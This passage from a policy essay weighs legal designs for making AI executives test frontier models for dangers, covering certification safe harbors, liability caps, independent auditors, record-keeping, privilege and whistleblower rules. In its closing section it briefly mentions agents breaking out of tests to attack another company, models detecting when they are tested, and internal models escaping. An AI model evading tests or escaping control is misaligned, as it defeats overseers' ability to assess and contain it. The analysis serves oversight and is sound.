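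Ball's exception for recklessness only partly answers the worry about protecting reckless people. A victim would still have to prove more than ordinary carelessness, and the best proof of recklessness is often that the company knew of the risk. A certified company that looked beyond its certifier's standards and found a new danger might lose protection that it would have kept by not looking. Ball also describes a weaker version, in which courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but victims could prove otherwise. That would let more lawsuits proceed, though fewer companies might join.

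A similar California bill, SB 813, stalled in 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that its backers planned a new version for 2026 that would change the type of legal protection. The backers included Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against granting blanket immunity in exchange for certification, because doing so could replace liability insurance with a cruder measure of risk.

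*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposes capping the liability of certified AI developers, as the US did for nuclear power in 1957. To qualify for the cap, developers would have to document their safety work in detail. The nuclear cap equals the most insurance the industry can buy, so victims get money quickly, but an accident could do far more damage than the cap covers.

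The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would give AI developers conditional immunity from civil lawsuits over certain errors. The text on congress.wiki defines a "model card" as a public document about a model's evaluation, limitations and safeguards that is at least as rigorous as those industry peers produce. Developers can easily meet this standard if the whole industry tests lightly.

In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta offered an amendment that would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information about serious AI risks in good faith (Latta, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Companies could also agree to delay a model if they first notified the government, which would have to keep the notice from the public.

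| Proposal | What a developer would do | What it would gain | What victims would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Pass yearly private audits | No lawsuits over users' misuse, with exceptions | Compensation for ordinary carelessness |
| Kierans and colleagues | Document dangers and get certified | A cap on damages | Compensation above the cap |
| Latta | Share risk information in good faith | An antitrust exemption | No right to sue for injury, but the notices stay secret |
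| Ramakrishnan | Employ independent investigators | No extra penalties after harm | Nothing |

Of these four, only Ramakrishnan's proposal is aimed at executives. A chief executive who fears prison gains little from a cap on her company's damages.

### Outside testers who report to a regulator

If outsiders choose the tests and send the results straight to a regulator, an executive can't cancel worrying tests or soften their conclusions. In one Sarbanes-Oxley study, auditors found most of the control problems, so outside testers may also find dangers that a company's own staff miss.

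In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have access to staff, training records and the insides of models. They write that developers can currently substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use their private information. They propose that auditors set their own criteria, and that a separate body supervise the auditors so that audits don't become a checkbox exercise. They define four levels of assurance. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

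Testers' independence is also hard to achieve. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading AI companies founded many of the main testing organisations, and that these organisations need the companies' permission to test their models. A tester who embarrasses a company may not get access next time. A levy on all developers could pay for the tests, and the regulator could assign the testers.

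Researchers without contracts face a different problem. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that companies' terms of service, and the way companies enforce them against misuse, discourage good-faith safety research. More than 350 people signed a letter calling for legal protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Protecting these researchers does victims very little harm, because the researchers don't release the models.

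US politicians have proposed several kinds of outside check:

- The Great American AI Act would require audits of four leading developers twice a year, while freezing state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
- Senate negotiators want the government to be able to block unsafe models, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
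- The White House has a voluntary scheme, but the Cato Institute (2026) objects that it doesn't publish the results, so the public can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe.

By mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Companies can also use deadlines to avoid scrutiny. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan under which a government body must evaluate each advanced model before release but can't block the release. If the evaluators run out of time, the developer can go ahead. A company could exploit this by handing over its most worrying model late, with poor documentation. The evaluation period should start only when the evaluators confirm that they have what they need.

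### Records that are hard to avoid or disguise

Kierans and colleagues want developers to record every capability they discover during development, including unexpected ones. For each major release, developers would also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough. The paper draws on research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. It recommends recording the reasons for difficult decisions, because a completed form can hide that nobody thought about the danger.

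The paper also argues, based partly on research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field, that thorough records reduce a careful company's legal risk. That research is weaker evidence than the outcomes of real cases, and the Sarbanes-Oxley data on companies that admitted weak controls suggest the opposite. Records are more likely to protect an executive if the law gives her credit for them.

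Missing records should also count against her. A European proposal, withdrawn in 2025, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty of care unless it proved otherwise. A similar presumption could apply to an executive in a civil case. In a criminal case prosecutors must prove guilt, so the law would have to make failing to keep the record a separate offence. Sarbanes-Oxley already allows up to twenty years in prison for destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation, but that doesn't help if nobody wrote anything down.

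Companies can nominally comply with a documentation rule by producing thousands of bland pages. Raw data and automatic logs are harder to sanitize than prose, so the law could require companies to keep them, along with a one-page note on each release decision that names the people who saw the results. Staff could still keep their real worries out of the record by discussing them over the phone.

### Privilege for advice but not for required tests

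To stop executives from using lawyers to keep tests secret, the law could state that privilege never covers the plans, data or results of a required test. The lawyer's advice about what to do next would stay private. This would extend the Capital One ruling, which denied protection to a report that the company would have needed even without a lawsuit.

An executive could get round this by having lawyers commission a secret rehearsal of the official test. If the rehearsal went badly, she could adjust the test until the model passed. The certificate should therefore disclose any such rehearsal, and the regulator should be able to see the data from it.

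Removing privilege from voluntary tests as well would probably be a mistake. Privilege can make an executive more willing to test, and lawmakers want to encourage companies to look for dangers nobody has listed.

### Protection for staff who speak up

A test that was never run leaves no results, but someone usually proposed it. Staff should be able to tell the regulator directly that an executive refused a test, without fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company. The internal reports that SB 53 requires are not enough, because a chief executive who refused the test may also control how the company responds to them.

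The protection has to cover refused tests as well as bad results, or it could discourage testing. Even then, companies might let fewer people propose or see research. Meta allegedly tightened control of its studies after the Haugen leak. Limiting research this way would be harder if at least two named scientists had to receive every required result and could contact the regulator about it.

Legal protection may help AI scientists less than it helped Danish air traffic controllers. The AI industry is very small, so a scientist who reports her chief executive may expect to lose her career even if nobody can lawfully dismiss her. Financial rewards could help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays successful whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases.

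### Who pays the executive's penalty

A fine does little to deter an executive if her company or its insurer pays it. The law could let the company pay for her defence but forbid it to pay, directly or indirectly, any penalty she receives for skipping a test or signing a false list. US law already forbids companies to pay the fines of executives convicted of bribing foreign officials.

Besides holding an executive liable for choosing not to look for danger, the law should guarantee cover for her legal costs and damages if she reports and fixes what she finds. Otherwise she could lose her insurance because of a bad test result.

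A board could get round the ban by awarding her a large bonus after the fine. Holding back part of her pay for several years, and cancelling it after a serious violation, would make this harder, but the board could still raise her salary in advance. How much these rules would change executives' behaviour is unknown.

### The chief executive under a combined rule

Suppose a country adopts all nine measures and sets the same penalty for harm whether or not the executive knew of the danger. It reduces the penalty only for executives who find, report and fix the danger. The chief executive's head of biosecurity asks for the laboratory trial.

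The trial is on the regulator's list of required trials, so the chief executive no longer decides whether to run it. If she releases the model without it, she pays a fine of a year's salary from her own pocket and can't run an AI company for five years, even if nobody is hurt. Because the trial takes eight weeks, she has to start it on an early version of the model and leave time for shorter checks on the final one. An outside laboratory runs the trial and sends the results to her and the regulator on the same day.

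Suppose the trial shows that the model helps novices make a virus. The executive can no longer hide the result, so she must fix the model, delay it or release it anyway. If she adds safeguards and they work when the laboratory repeats the trial, she can sign the list of tests and release the model, and prosecutors can't use the first result against her. If she releases the model unfixed, prosecutors can use everything against her, and she gets no discount.

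She may still lose her bonus and a large share of the market while she waits. Latta's amendment would help by letting competitors agree to wait too, but the penalty would have to outweigh what she could gain by going ahead alone.

**After harm occurs.** A year later, someone finds a way round the safeguards and starts an outbreak. Investigators have the results, the signed list and the note of her decision. Because she found the danger, reported it and made a fix that passed an independent test, she faces a reduced penalty at most. The victims can still sue the company and show the jury both trials. If she had skipped the trial, she would face the full penalty and a second one for skipping it, so she is better off having looked for the danger.

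### Where the rule still fails

**Required tests can miss dangers.** A list of required tests drawn up before summer 2026 might not have covered agents breaking out of a test and attacking another company. An executive who has passed every required test can also stop looking for other dangers. Partly for this reason, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, advise lawmakers to be careful before letting compliance with regulations block lawsuits. Courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, which gives companies a reason to do more than the rules require.

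The combined rule could follow this approach by protecting executives from liability only for the dangers they tested for. It could also reserve part of each outside tester's time for unannounced tests, and offer the same credit for dangers that a company finds voluntarily. These changes would encourage companies to look beyond the checklist, but they can't make anyone search for a danger that nobody has imagined.

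A company that wants to avoid finding danger can satisfy a requirement to run a trial by running one that is too small to detect it. In the 2025 virus trial, about 6.6% of the people without AI finished the core tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual statistical threshold, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as the 2025 trial had. If only ten people used the model, there would be about a one-in-four chance that none of them finished, even if the model had doubled the rate.

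The regulator can set a minimum size, but it's harder to write a rule against half-hearted work. Staff might give the testers a weaker version of the model or withhold the techniques that bring out its full abilities. Models that can detect testing create a similar problem even at an honest company.

If the duty to test a model begins at release, it doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, even though such a model could escape or be stolen. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use. The duty could instead begin when staff start using the model widely, but a company could then dispute what "widely" means.

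**Executives who leave.** A chief executive may have retired by the time anyone is hurt. She should remain liable for what she signed, and the company should hold back part of her pay long enough that she could lose it if harm emerges after she leaves. Her successor might prefer not to look for dangers she left behind, but companies with new managers were more likely to disclose weak financial controls. Lawmakers could build on this tendency by giving a new chief executive six months to report inherited dangers and receive full credit for doing so.

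Once a company expects damages that it can't pay, further damages no longer deter it. Ramakrishnan warns that it may then take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Personal penalties would still give its executives something to lose, unless they expect to lose everything anyway.

**Companies that move abroad.** The rule could apply to any model sold in the country, wherever the company built it. That would work for a company that needs the country's customers and runs the model on its own servers. It wouldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model for anyone to download. Ramakrishnan points out that liability can encourage developers to publish models this way, because a company that runs its own model can keep logs linking it to an attack, while victims of an attack that used a downloaded model may never learn which model it was. A regulator could order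 websites in its own country to remove an untested model, but it couldn't recall copies people had already made.
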